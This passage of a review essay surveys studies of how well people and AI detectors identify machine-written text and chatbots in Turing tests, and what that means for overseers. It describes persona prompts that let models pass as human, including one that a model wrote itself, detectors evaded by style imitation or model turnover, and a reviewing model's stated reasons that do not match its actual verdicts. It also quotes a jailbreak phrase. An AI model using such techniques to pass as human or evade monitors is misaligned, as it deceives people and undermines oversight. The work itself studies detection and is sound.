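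If these effects are additive, a correctly labeled AI story would still beat a correctly labeled human story, though by less than in a blind test. The label effect is better supported because hundreds of readers saw each label. The comparison between human and AI fiction rests on three stories of each kind, and a different choice of human authors could easily change the result.

Other researchers have repeatedly found label effects. PsyPost describes sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants, in which readers gave creative writing lower ratings if they thought it came from an AI. In the first five, this penalty remained whether the ChatGPT texts were poems or prose, used first or third person, or had human characters or aliens and robots. It also remained when researchers tried to talk readers out of it, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. *Everyone prefers human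 writers, including AI* (2025) reports that a human label gave texts an advantage of 13.7 percentage points among human readers. Since the same text gets different ratings under different labels, those ratings at least partly reflect something other than the text.

Sears and Weisberg gave 905 people a human story and an AI story on the same theme and asked which one a human had written. In one experiment 39 per cent were right, and in the other 52 per cent. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) mentions only the lower figure, while the preprint's abstract describes both results as no better than chance.

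If the 905 people were divided about evenly between the two experiments, 39 per cent accuracy is clearly below chance, with an interval of roughly 35 to 44 per cent. Like the judges who met the persona-prompted GPT-4.5 in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, these readers noticed a difference between the human and the machine but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The gap between 39 and 52 per cent is also too large to be explained by which readers happened to take part. Something about the stories or the task must have differed between the experiments, and a single accuracy figure for "AI fiction" would hide that difference.

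The ratings may explain the low score. Readers liked the AI stories better, but they also rated a story higher when they believed a human wrote it. Readers who assumed the better story was the human one would therefore tend to choose wrongly. This is only a guess about what readers were thinking, but if it's right, a taste for good prose would be little help in spotting the AI stories. That fits the finding reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* that familiarity with fiction didn't help, while experience with AI systems did.

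The greater danger for overseers is treating polish as a sign that the content is correct. In three of the studies Ramos reviewed, on personal statements and surgical manuscripts, evaluators often thought the AI documents were better. Ramos argues that polish was never good evidence of an applicant's merit, and that checking a paper's methods and results takes the same work whoever wrote it.

### What a warning changes

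All the judges so far scored poorly even though they knew the text might be machine-written, if only because the experimenter asked them about it. Unwarned people seem likely to do worse, and Kober and colleagues tested this with conversations. Their 21 participants, all women, talked with virtual avatars whose words came from either an AI or a human experimenter. Accuracy was 85 per cent when participants knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI, and 52 per cent when they didn't.

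This effect would be huge if it held up in a larger study, but it is hard to know with only 21 people. Even if all 21 had taken part under both conditions, Ramos's type of interval would run from about 65 to 95 per cent with a warning and from 32 to 71 per cent without one, which overlap slightly. These intervals are probably too wide if participants had several conversations each, but a sample of 21 women may also be unusual in ways that no interval can account for.

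Warning people that they may be dealing with a machine probably helps more in conversation, where a suspicious judge can ask awkward questions, than in reading. The readers in the experiments above knew that some of the texts came from machines but still did badly. A warning won't make people more accurate if they judge by pronouns and family stories.

Scarfe and colleagues (2024) studied university exam markers who didn't know about the experiment. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, they submitted answers written entirely by GPT-4 to exams in five undergraduate psychology modules at a British university, under the names of invented students. The markers failed to flag 94 per cent of the AI submissions and gave them marks that were, on average, half a grade boundary higher than those of real students.

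Markers may be better at recognising AI writing than this result suggests, because an accusation of cheating is serious and a marker may not report a mere suspicion. If markers flagged 6 per cent of the AI scripts and 0.5 per cent of the real ones, their d′ would be about 1, much better than that of most judges in this section, but their criterion would be extremely strict. The experiment shows how well the examination system performs, which matters more to a university because the outcome is the same whether markers had no suspicions or kept them to themselves. The same applies to an overseer who doubts an AI's output but needs a strong reason to reject it.

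The high marks are harder to interpret. GPT-4 may have written better answers than the average student, in which case the markers graded the work correctly but were wrong about its author. The markers may also have been too generous to fluent answers. Deciding between these explanations would require an independent check of the answers.

Book reviews give some idea of what makes readers suspicious when they haven't been told to look for AI text. Dibia used a language model to score 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers for any suggestion that an AI had written the book. The suspicion was clear in 4.4 per cent of the reviews. The figure was 35.1 per cent (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI and below 6 per cent in every other category. Some reviewers seemed to use "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Others had evidence, such as an author who didn't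 seem to exist or a chatbot's replies left in the text.

Nobody knows which of these books an AI wrote, so the reviews can't show how accurately readers identify machine-written text. Readers of a book on generative AI may be primed to think of chatbots, or such books may actually contain more machine-written text. But evidence such as a missing author differs from the cues in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments, because it comes from information that experimenters usually remove and readers can use it without judging style.

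### Genre, length and language

Accuracy varies widely even within one genre, the personal statement. The two raters in Goodman and colleagues' study identified nearly all the AI statements written for would-be physical therapists. Seventeen admissions readers scored only 56 per cent on statements for medical school, and eight spine surgeons couldn't distinguish real fellowship applications from AI ones. The studies differed in their readers, prompts and human applicants, and any of these could matter more than the genre. Skilled readers can do far better than average. In one of Ramos's studies, two expert poets both picked out the AI poem.

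Longer texts contain more evidence, so they ought to be easier to identify, but the clues in them aren't independent, which limits the benefit. If each passage gave the reader an independent clue, d′ would grow with the square root of the length. A reader with a d′ of 0.2 on a 350-word passage, who gets about 54 per cent right, would have a d′ of about 0.53 on a 2,500-word manuscript and get about 60 per cent right. But a reader who wrongly takes technical vocabulary as a sign of human expertise will find more of it on every page, and grow more convinced without becoming more accurate. In the study of surgical manuscripts, which were about 2,500 words long, twenty experienced surgeons got 54 per cent right. That sample is too small to show whether the extra length helped a little or not at all.

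Language may explain some of the variation, since models have usually had less training text in smaller languages. The score of 66 per cent for Hungarian stories, well above those for English short stories, fits this idea. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the Hungarian and English studies used different stories and readers, and neither gave the same task in both languages. A study of translations from English into Arabic seems to point the other way. Its twenty university instructors recognised only 28 per cent of the machine translations, the lowest text result in Ramos's review. Without a false-alarm rate, it is unclear whether they noticed a difference but took the machine versions for the human ones, or noticed none and were reluctant to answer "machine".

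## How well people identify a machine in conversation

Judges in a live conversation can ask questions, which should give them an advantage over readers who have only the clues in a text. Most readers of profiles, stories and news articles scored close to 50 per cent. Some judges in live conversations have done very well, but others did worse than chance.

### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

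Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. In each round, the judge exchanged messages with a human and an AI on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. Messages could be no longer than 300 characters, and a typical conversation had only eight messages between both sides.

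The language models had one of two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. It also included the instructions given to human players and some recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges picked the AI as the human across 1,023 games.

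| AI witness | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, up from 36 per cent without it, although the underlying model was the same. If a description of a character can change verdicts this much, the verdicts are poor evidence of the model's competence, which is what an overseer needs to know.

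Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models in an exploratory study. The 73 per cent therefore shows how well a model can do with a persona selected to pass as human. A typical chatbot, which has no reason to hide what it is, would be easier to recognise. In a separate study by Rathi, Bergen and Jones, *Judging the Judges*, people read transcripts of conversations with GPT-4o under several prompts. They judged it to be human 30 per cent of the time with a minimal prompt, 64 per cent when it was told to be moody and sarcastic, and 84 per cent when it was told to write informally and make spelling mistakes. They judged real humans to be human only 73 per cent of the time.

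For a model to pass as human, someone has to work out how it should behave. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a press release about the three-party test, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. The Finnish test gives some reason to doubt that this is still true. Segersven and Henttonen described their experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 in a few sentences and asked it to write the prompt. It recommended incomplete sentences, small hesitations and the occasional evasive answer, and it advised against lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly validation. This prompt produced the near-even result in the Finnish games.

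### Why 73 per cent is stronger evidence than 50 per cent

Judges who score near 50 per cent may not be trying. But lack of effort can't explain why judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time, because guessing moves results towards 50 per cent. If a fifth of the verdicts on GPT-4.5 were random guesses, judges must have picked it in about 79 per cent of the remaining games.

The judges distinguished GPT-4.5 with a persona from a person almost as well as they distinguished ELIZA from one, but they tended to label GPT-4.5 as the human and the person as the machine. On the single-item scale, their d′ was about 1.0 for ELIZA and about −0.9 for GPT-4.5 with a persona. Reversing their verdicts would have made them more accurate with this version of GPT-4.5 but less accurate with the same model without a persona.

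Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can seem more human than a real person because judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AI systems behave, and the machine can fit that idea better. GPT-4.5 had instructions to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, while the human witnesses had no character to play. Jones and Bergen suspect that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had been given the same instructions.

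Five minutes is a short time to question two witnesses, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants, who had to talk for the full fifteen minutes and exchanged a median of 22 messages with each witness. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they replaced it with GPT-5, using the same persona prompt. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of 150 games, which is only just significantly above half after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.05). They picked LLaMa-3.1 in 56 per cent.

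The fall from 73 to 59 per cent doesn't show that the extra time helped, because the model changed as well. LLaMa-3.1 is a better comparison. Its score among Prolific judges fell from 65 per cent in the short games to 56 per cent in the long ones. A drop that large would occur by chance about one time in nine, so it is only weak evidence that the extra time helped. Even if it did, it only raised the judges' accuracy from below chance to about chance.

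### Which questions worked

Judges mostly made small talk. In 61 per cent of the five-minute games they asked about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and in 50 per cent they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12 per cent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing illustrated with chess and arithmetic problems.

Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least effective for telling humans from machines. Language models have never felt the wind or been in love, but they have learned from the large amount people have written about both.

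Judges did best when they said something strange, such as a string of nonsense words, or tried a jailbreak, a message like "Ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model drop its instructions. Strange messages may work because they are unlike the conversations the model has learned to continue. However, few judges sent such messages, and Jones and Bergen note that those who did may have been more skilful. To find out, researchers would have to assign questions to judges at random.

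The students' results give some support to the idea that skill matters more than the choice of question. They asked more logic and maths questions than the Prolific participants, who preferred emotional and taboo subjects. But the students were more accurate with all but one type of question, so their choice of questions can't be the main reason they did better. They may have benefited from sharing a campus with the human witness, since they could ask about lunch spots and local slang. The model's prompt listed the current psychology courses, but these are only a small part of what students know about their university.

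Similarly, judges most often explained their verdicts by the witness's style, in 27 per cent of games, but they were more accurate when they relied on how directly the witness handled questions or on something the witness didn't know. When asked about an obscure treaty, a person who has never heard of it says so, while a language model tends to answer. A model therefore has to pretend not to know some things to pass as human.

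A prompt can tell a model to seem ignorant, and then a gap in its knowledge no longer points to a human. Temtsin and colleagues note that in an earlier test by Jones and Bergen's group, the prompt told GPT-4 that it didn't know much and was bad at maths. They compare this with Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, for whom judges may have made allowances.

Half of the judges in Finland began by looking at language, which was their least accurate strategy. They treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 rounds of questions, and were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. Judges who asked about technical limits or about the witness's memories and tastes did somewhat better, though the result for technical questions fell just short of statistical significance.

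The language cue failed with machines even though it had worked with people. Sociologists have long used the same game to test whether an outsider can pass as a member of a group, and Segersven and Henttonen report that language was consistently the best way to catch human impostors. People who don't belong to a group usually haven't mastered its way of speaking. Judges seem to have applied this rule to machines, for which fluent slang is easy. Overseers may be making the same mistake when they take a model's command of technical vocabulary as a sign that it understands the subject, which would be a reasonable inference about a person.

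### Experiments in which judges did better

In each of 37 games, Temtsin and colleagues put a judge in a room at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand with two laptops, one connected to a human in another room and the other to GPT-4-Turbo. The games had no time limit, and each person took part only once, after practising with the chat software. The judge correctly identified the machine in 36 of the games, typically after about twelve minutes.

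The researchers also ran Turing's original game with a man and a woman, to set the pass mark for the machine. Judges identified the two correctly in 16 of 37 games, or 43 per cent, after an average of 24 minutes. The judges who caught GPT-4-Turbo were different people from the same university, so they are unlikely to have been exceptionally perceptive. The machine must have been easier to recognise than a man pretending to be a woman.

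Its prompt probably contributed to this. The model had to pose as a student at the university, but also answer "in formal language", in no more than two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors, and rarely ask a question back. Few students chat like that. It was also supposed to wait before answering, as if thinking and typing, which a language model can't do by itself. Unless the chat software added a delay, the speed of the replies may have revealed that it was a machine.

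*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an online experiment in which 17 people joined group chats with AI agents. The four participants in each room talked for three minutes and then said which of the others were human, without knowing how many humans to expect. The human judges were 72 per cent accurate.

The reported accuracy of 72 per cent may be no better than judges would have achieved by calling every guest a machine. Di Maio and colleagues state that an answer counted as correct only if it named every human in the room and no machines, which a random guess would achieve one time in eight. But their other figures fit a score for each guest separately. Half of the guests whom judges called human were human (a precision of 0.50), and judges found 66 per cent of the humans (a recall of 0.66). If accuracy was also scored this way, 72 per cent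 implies that about 28 in every 100 guests were human. Judges would have missed about 10 of them and mistaken about 18 machines for people, making 28 errors. Someone who called every guest a machine would also have made 28 errors.

The judges still had some skill. On the same reading, they flagged about 74 per cent of the machines and 34 per cent of the humans, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. That is close to how well Jones and Bergen's judges distinguished ELIZA from people. The machines in the hotel were small, freely downloadable models with at most about 20 billion parameters, and their messages stood out. Humans wrote about five words per message, while the machines wrote more than three times as many, sent more messages and made about half as many spelling mistakes.

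### Model, prompt, time and incentives

The prompt has the best-supported effect, because Jones and Bergen varied it within one experiment and assigned witnesses at random. Adding a persona raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 percentage points and LLaMa-3.1's by 18. The prompt also explains much of the apparent conflict with Temtsin and colleagues. Students in San Diego who faced GPT-4o with a minimal prompt were right 83 per cent of the time. That is much closer to the New Zealand result of 97 per cent than to the 27 per cent that all judges achieved against GPT-4.5 with a persona.

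The model matters too. GPT-4.5 scored 17 points more than LLaMa-3.1 when both had the persona prompt, and 15 points more than GPT-4o when both had the minimal one. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, also compared two models under one prompt, in games with a single witness. Judges called GPT-4 human 54 per cent of the time and real people human 67 per cent of the time, for a d′ of about 0.3, so they could tell the two apart slightly, despite the paper's title. A second group of judges could not tell GPT-4o from real people, calling them human 77 and 71 per cent of the time respectively. However, this second group were undergraduates, so the model was not the only thing that changed.

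The effect of time is harder to measure. Temtsin and colleagues suspect that machines have passed in other experiments because the time limits were short. But in their own games, duration didn't predict accuracy, and judges correctly identified the machine in all four games that lasted five minutes or less. The judges decided when to stop, though. They probably stopped early when the machine was obvious and continued when they were unsure, which would hide any benefit of a longer conversation.

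The Finnish games also had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes, yet judges did no better than chance, so removing the limit is clearly not enough. But each participant was a judge and a witness at once, and asked only about five questions on average. Judges in the fifteen-minute games in the United States probably asked about twice as many. The number of questions may be a better measure of a judge's opportunity to identify the machine than the number of minutes, though Jones and Bergen found no relation between the number of messages and accuracy in their fifteen-minute games.

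None of these researchers varied the incentives, so their effect is unknown. Jones and Bergen's students received course credit, and the Finnish participants entered a draw for four €50 gift cards. Jones and Bergen say they would like to test paying participants for accuracy.

Some indirect evidence suggests that effort or setting matters. Jones and Bergen's judges recognised ELIZA in only 77 per cent of the short games, while judges in New Zealand recognised GPT-4-Turbo in 97 per cent. It is hard to believe that ELIZA is the better imitator. Its rudeness misled some judges, but others may not have tried hard in a series of quick online games. A judge who comes to a laboratory for a single game, with an experimenter waiting outside, may take it more seriously. If so, the results from San Diego understate how well attentive people can identify a machine, although paying attention would not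 by itself help a judge who thinks slang proves that a speaker is human.

### Expert questioners and newer models

The most accurate judges in these experiments were not experts. Temtsin and colleagues excluded people from computer science and philosophy departments because Turing said in 1952 that the judge should not be an expert on machines. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting specialists in AI or psychology to see whether anyone can reliably identify a model with a good persona, and giving judges feedback to see whether they learn. In the Turing Hotel, 13 of the 17 people worked or studied in computing, but the other four are too few for a comparison.

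Experts on the subject being discussed may be better at identifying a machine than experts on AI. Segersven and Henttonen describe a 2025 study by Segersven and Arminen in which rock climbers questioned a language model that posed as a climber. Its answers got the facts and the slang right but were unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. This seems to contradict Jones and Bergen's finding that questions about human experience work badly, but the questioners' expertise may explain the difference. A climber knows what it is like to be frightened on a rock face and can tell when a description is wrong, whereas almost anyone's description of falling in love sounds plausible. An overseer who specializes in the subject has the same advantage.

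These results also go out of date quickly. The newest AI witness in these tests is ChatGPT 5.2, which took part in the Finnish games in May 2026. The 97 per cent accuracy in New Zealand was measured with a much older model. Newer models are unlikely to be worse at imitation, so anyone planning to rely on judges today should give more weight to the failures than to the successes.

### Questioning compared with reading

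*Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains the theoretical advantage of questioning. The reader of a finished text "inherits an experiment", while a questioner helps to design one. Suppose that half the witnesses are machines. The best accuracy that any judge could reach is

best accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between how often humans and machines produce any given kind of transcript. If 70 per cent of humans and 20 per cent of machines admit to not knowing an obscure fact, TV is at least 0.5, and a judge who relies on this sign alone will be right 75 per cent of the time. If the judge asks about the weather and both give the same range of answers, TV is 0 and no judge can beat chance. Questioners can raise the limit by asking better questions, and readers can't.

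Once a conversation is over, a reader of the transcript has everything the questioner had except the timing of the replies. The highest accuracy each could reach in identifying the machine is therefore nearly the same. Questioners have an advantage only if they pay more attention or ask for evidence that they in particular know how to interpret.

In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had 109 students each read 50 of 500 transcripts from an earlier Turing test. The students were right 48.6 per cent of the time, compared with 64.8 per cent for the people who had asked the questions. They did worst with the most successful version of GPT-4, identifying it as a machine only 22 per cent of the time. They were evidently paying attention, since they recognised ELIZA 85 per cent of the time.

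The 16-point gap suggests that questioning matters a great deal. However, the readers were undergraduates, while the questioners had found the test through social media and chosen to play, so they may have been more interested in AI or better at recognising it. The researchers warned that they could not separate this difference between the groups from the effect of reading rather than questioning.

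*Judging the Judges* removed the problem by recruiting questioners and readers from the same student population at the same time. A total of 111 students played 616 live games, and 50 others each read 50 of the transcripts. The questioners were right 64 per cent of the time and the readers 60 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The d′ values were also close, at about 0.8 for questioners and 0.7 for readers. Most of the original gap therefore probably came from the choice of participants.

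The second study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from questioning over reading. The reported test statistic (z = 0.87) implies a 95 per cent interval for the difference of very roughly 5 points in the readers' favour to 13 points in the questioners'. The questioners may also have wasted their advantage by making small talk, which gets answers that any reader could have judged.

Longer transcripts don't seem to help readers. In the 2024 study, readers did worse on longer ones. This may be because questioners could end a game early when the witness gave itself away, which would leave the clearest evidence in the short transcripts. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) reports that the length of online group discussions had no significant overall effect on whether readers could identify the human conversation, and that their accuracy was close to chance for threads of 16 posts.

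### What this suggests for overseers who read logs

Many overseers never talk to the system they supervise and instead read records of what it did, often afterward. The better-controlled study is less alarming for them than the 2024 result. It suggests that they lose only a little by not asking the questions themselves, at least if the alternative is an untrained person chatting with the system.

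Ordinary logs are less informative than the transcripts that Rathi and colleagues' readers saw, in which someone was trying to expose a machine. Customers and colleagues who use an AI system mostly want to get something done and have no reason to test it. One remedy is to have a skilled person question the system, or a sample of its work, and pass the transcripts to other reviewers. If readers do nearly as well as questioners, those reviewers don't need to repeat the questioning.

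Adding readers can reduce accuracy when most of them are wrong. If five readers voted on the version of GPT-4o that wrote informally and misspelled words, and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about 97 per cent of the time. But the transcripts may contain evidence that people overlook. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), a commercial AI detector picked out the human in 89 per cent of pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's test, compared with 55 per cent for the original judges.

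Questioning could be more useful for finding a model's mistakes than for identifying it as a machine. In a Turing test, the machine has instructions to hide that it is a machine. A model that has made an honest error has nothing to hide, and an overseer can ask for its sources, have it repeat a calculation, or change one detail of the problem to see whether the answer changes as it should. But a fluent model may defend its error, leaving the overseer with a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer. None of these experiments measured which happens more often, because their judges only had to decide whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

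## Why judges fail and which judges do better

A judge may mistake a machine for a person because there were no signs to tell them apart, or because the judge overlooked or misread signs that were there. Zhao and colleagues call the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout.

When an overseer approves a wrong answer, the remedy depends on whether the mistake was visible in the answer. If it wasn't, a more careful reader would have approved the answer too, and the overseer needs more material, such as the system's sources or a second run of the calculation. If the mistake was visible, a trained overseer, a better reader or a checking tool might have caught it.

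To test whether a judge failed for lack of evidence, researchers can give the same material to a different judge. If a program or a more skilled reader succeeds, the evidence was there. If they also fail, it may still have been there, because an even better judge might succeed.

### Evidence that people missed

Zhao and colleagues made this comparison with answers about eight short stories from a psychological test, in which characters lie, joke or misunderstand each other. They made 119 pairs of a human answer and a GPT-4 answer, and 120 pairs of a human answer and a GPT-5 answer. Each of the 3,824 human judges saw one pair.

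The researchers chose 12 features that judges had mentioned when explaining their verdicts, including length, punctuation, typing errors, repetition and variety of vocabulary, and measured how the two answers in each pair differed on them. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weights each difference and adds them up, to predict which answer came from the human. The regression was 98.3 per cent accurate for GPT-4 and 92.5 per cent accurate for GPT-5.

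People did much worse. When the AI answers came from GPT-4, their d′ was 1.36 when they looked for the AI's answer and 1.10 when they looked for the human's. When the answers came from GPT-5, it fell to 0.77 and 0.27. GPT-5 judged the same pairs with a d′ of 2.09 and 2.01, not far below the scoring method's ceiling of about 2.6. These values imply that people were right roughly 65 per cent of the time when looking for GPT-5's answer and 55 per cent when looking for the human's, while GPT-5 was right about 90 per cent of the time in both tasks.

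People therefore failed mostly because they missed available evidence. Some evidence disappeared between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but the statistical model's accuracy fell by only about 6 percentage points, while people's fell by roughly 12 to 17.

To see what went wrong, Zhao and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression to the judges' choices. This gave them two lists of weights: e, which best identifies the source, and r, which best predicts what the judges answered. They compared the lists with a measure they call alignment:

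alignment = (e · r) / (|e| |r|)

Alignment is 1 if judges weight the features exactly right, 0 if their weights are unrelated to the right ones, and −1 if they treat every sign of a machine as a sign of a human and vice versa. When the AI answers came from GPT-5, people scored 0.62 when looking for the AI and 0.35 when looking for the human. GPT-5 as a judge scored 0.92 in both tasks.

Judges still relied partly on length, which had been a good way to identify GPT-4's answers, even though GPT-5's answers were about as long as people's. GPT-5's answers differed from people's mainly in having denser punctuation and fewer typing errors, but judges made little use of these signs.

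A language model isn't necessarily a good judge. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer whether Zhao and colleagues asked it to find the AI's answer or the human's. This was correct when it was looking for the AI's answer, but when it was looking for the human's, it did worse than chance, with a d′ of −1.11.

The comparison with the regression is a little unfair to people. The regression was trained on labelled pairs about the same eight stories, while each person saw a single pair without practice. It also wasn't fully automatic, because experimenters had to mark repetition and factual slips by hand. GPT-5 is a better comparison because it had no labelled examples either, although its own style may have been easy for it to recognise.

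*Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese study, found an even larger gap. It compared 100 comments that members of the public had sent to government agencies with 350 comments by seven AI systems. A classifier that counted function words, pairs of parts of speech and phrase patterns was 99.8 per cent accurate. The 403 people who were shown eight of the texts did poorly.

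In that survey, a text by OpenAI's o1 passed as human more often than one by the older GPT-4o. Yet o1's writing was no closer to human writing overall than GPT-4o's, by the researchers' measurements. They suggest that readers took the greater fluency and polish of o1's text for a human quality. But the survey used only one text from each model, so the difference may come from those particular texts.

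Conversations also contain evidence that judges miss. For *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager and colleagues took 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's Turing test. GPTZero, a commercial detector that read only the witnesses' messages, was right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the original judges. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 78 per cent and GPT-5.5 reached 76 per cent, while GPT-4 was no better than chance. A classifier trained on word frequencies was right only 47 per cent of the time, so the evidence was not in the individual words. A small language model trained on labelled conversations reached 78 per cent.

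The persona prompt misled the language models in much the same way as it misled people.

| Judge | Correct when the AI had no persona | Correct when the AI had a persona |
|---|---|---|
| People | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |

GPTZero did about as well with a persona as without one. But it was right only 59 per cent of the time about ELIZA, which both language models recognised every time. GPTZero detects the statistical patterns of modern language models, and ELIZA's stock phrases don't have them. Hager and colleagues also point out that the best automatic judges are newer than the models they judged and may have seen text from those models in training, so they might do worse against models of their own generation.

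### Whether judges can say what guided them

An overseer who rejects an output usually has to give a reason, which others may use to fix the system or train new overseers. The reason is only useful for this if it is what actually led to the rejection. Zhao and colleagues tested judges' access to their own reasons, which they call "meta-readout", by asking every judge to explain their choice in writing. They used GPT-4o to record which of the 12 features each explanation mentioned, and whether the judge took the feature as a sign of a human or of a machine. Then they compared these stated reasons with the weights that predicted the judges' choices.

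GPT-5 and people were about equally good at naming the features that had influenced their own choices, though GPT-5 was slightly better when the task was to find the AI. GPT-5 was much worse than people at saying whether it had treated those features as signs of a human or of AI. For example, it described detail, readability and an analytical tone as signs of AI, although in its choices it had treated all three as signs of a human. The alignment between its stated and actual weights was only about 0.30 in both tasks, significantly lower than people's.

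This result doesn't show whether any one judge knew what had guided them, because each person made only one judgement. The researchers averaged everyone's explanations and compared the average with weights fitted to everyone's choices. They found that people as a group described fairly well what had influenced the group's choices. Testing whether individuals can do the same would require many judgements from each person.

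The finding about GPT-5 fits a result for newer models. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 whether people or AI systems had written various documents, and why. In 9.5 per cent of its explanations for human texts, the model cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four verdicts changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt. The date, though a plausible reason, therefore made little or no difference to the verdict. Anyone who uses an AI system to review another system's work should test the reviewing system's stated reasons in this way before acting on them.

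### Automatic detectors

The best automated detectors are now far more accurate than most people on ordinary AI text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages and matching AI passages, from novels to restaurant reviews. The commercial detector Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or AI text for human text. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31 and 78 per cent of the human passages, depending on the genre, so no single accuracy figure applies to all AI detectors.

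General-purpose models have since caught up. Desai and colleagues tested ten of them with a simple prompt on about 36,000 documents from 24 public datasets. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97 per cent of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One author works for Pangram, but the paper's main finding is that cheaper general-purpose models now match Pangram's product. The improvement is recent. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged who wrote the prose with 55 per cent accuracy, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94 per cent.

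Detectors miss more AI text when someone has disguised it or when the AI only reworked a person's material. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026. The detectors missed at most 1 per cent of passages written from a basic prompt. They missed 10 to 18 per cent when a model had read five passages by an author and imitated the style, and 24 to 29 per cent when the imitation was of scientific writing. In Desai and colleagues' sample, even the strongest models recognised only about 80 per cent of texts in which an AI had written up or edited a person's ideas.

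Detectors can also fail suddenly when a new model comes out. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on each company's older models and tested them on its next one, allowing about 1 per cent of human abstracts to be flagged by mistake. For 18 of the 20 new models, the detectors caught at least 85 per cent of the rewrites. They caught 27 per cent for GPT-5 and 3.8 per cent for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors.

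Nakajima and Mizuno then tested Pangram 3.3.2, the same version that had caught every plainly prompted passage in Epoch AI's test. It missed 6.5 per cent of GPT-5's rewrites but 79.8 per cent of Muse-Glimmer's. Over the same period it wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, so nobody could have inferred from its false-alarm rate that it was missing so much. Detectors have the same weakness as the people who went on judging GPT-5 by length, because both relied on what an earlier model's writing looked like.

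The same could happen to tools that detect a model's mistakes. A tool that caught nearly every mistake last year's model made may miss those the next model makes, so its users should test it again on each new model.

### Choosing better judges

The best human results come from Russell and colleagues, who paid nine freelancers two dollars an article to judge whether a person or an AI had written magazine and newspaper pieces of under 1,000 words. Of the first five, who had varied backgrounds, four didn't use language models for writing and were close to chance. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and made almost no mistakes. The researchers then recruited four more people with experience like the fifth's, and all four did well on the same 60 articles.

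These five experienced readers then judged four more sets of 60 articles, half of them by AI. The AI articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with paraphrasing, and o1-pro with and without instructions to sound human. Those instructions told o1-pro to avoid the clues that the readers had said they looked for. Across all five sets, 300 articles in total, the readers' majority verdict was wrong once, when it labeled an o1-pro article as human. Among the detectors of the time, only Pangram did about as well.

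The readers had no training or feedback, so they must have already had the skill. They knew which words language models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the other four took any unusual word as a sign of AI. Those four also expected people to use more correct grammar than machines, when the opposite was true.

Five people can show that the task is possible, but not how common the skill is or where it comes from. The researchers noticed the first reader because of an excellent score, so that result is weak evidence about AI use in general. The other four are better evidence, because the researchers chose them for their background and they then succeeded. But they also write and edit for a living, and a good eye for prose may have mattered as much as their use of AI.

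Larger studies give mixed results on whether familiarity with AI helps. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 397 people listened to spoken dialogues in an online game. Those who described themselves as most familiar with AI were right 78.8 per cent of the time, against 64.2 per cent for the least familiar. Younger players also did better, so age may explain part of the difference. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who used chatbots at least a few times a week were better at finding GPT-5's answer, and they didn't rely on length in the same way as other participants. They were no better at finding the human's answer, and with GPT-4 they were no better at either task.

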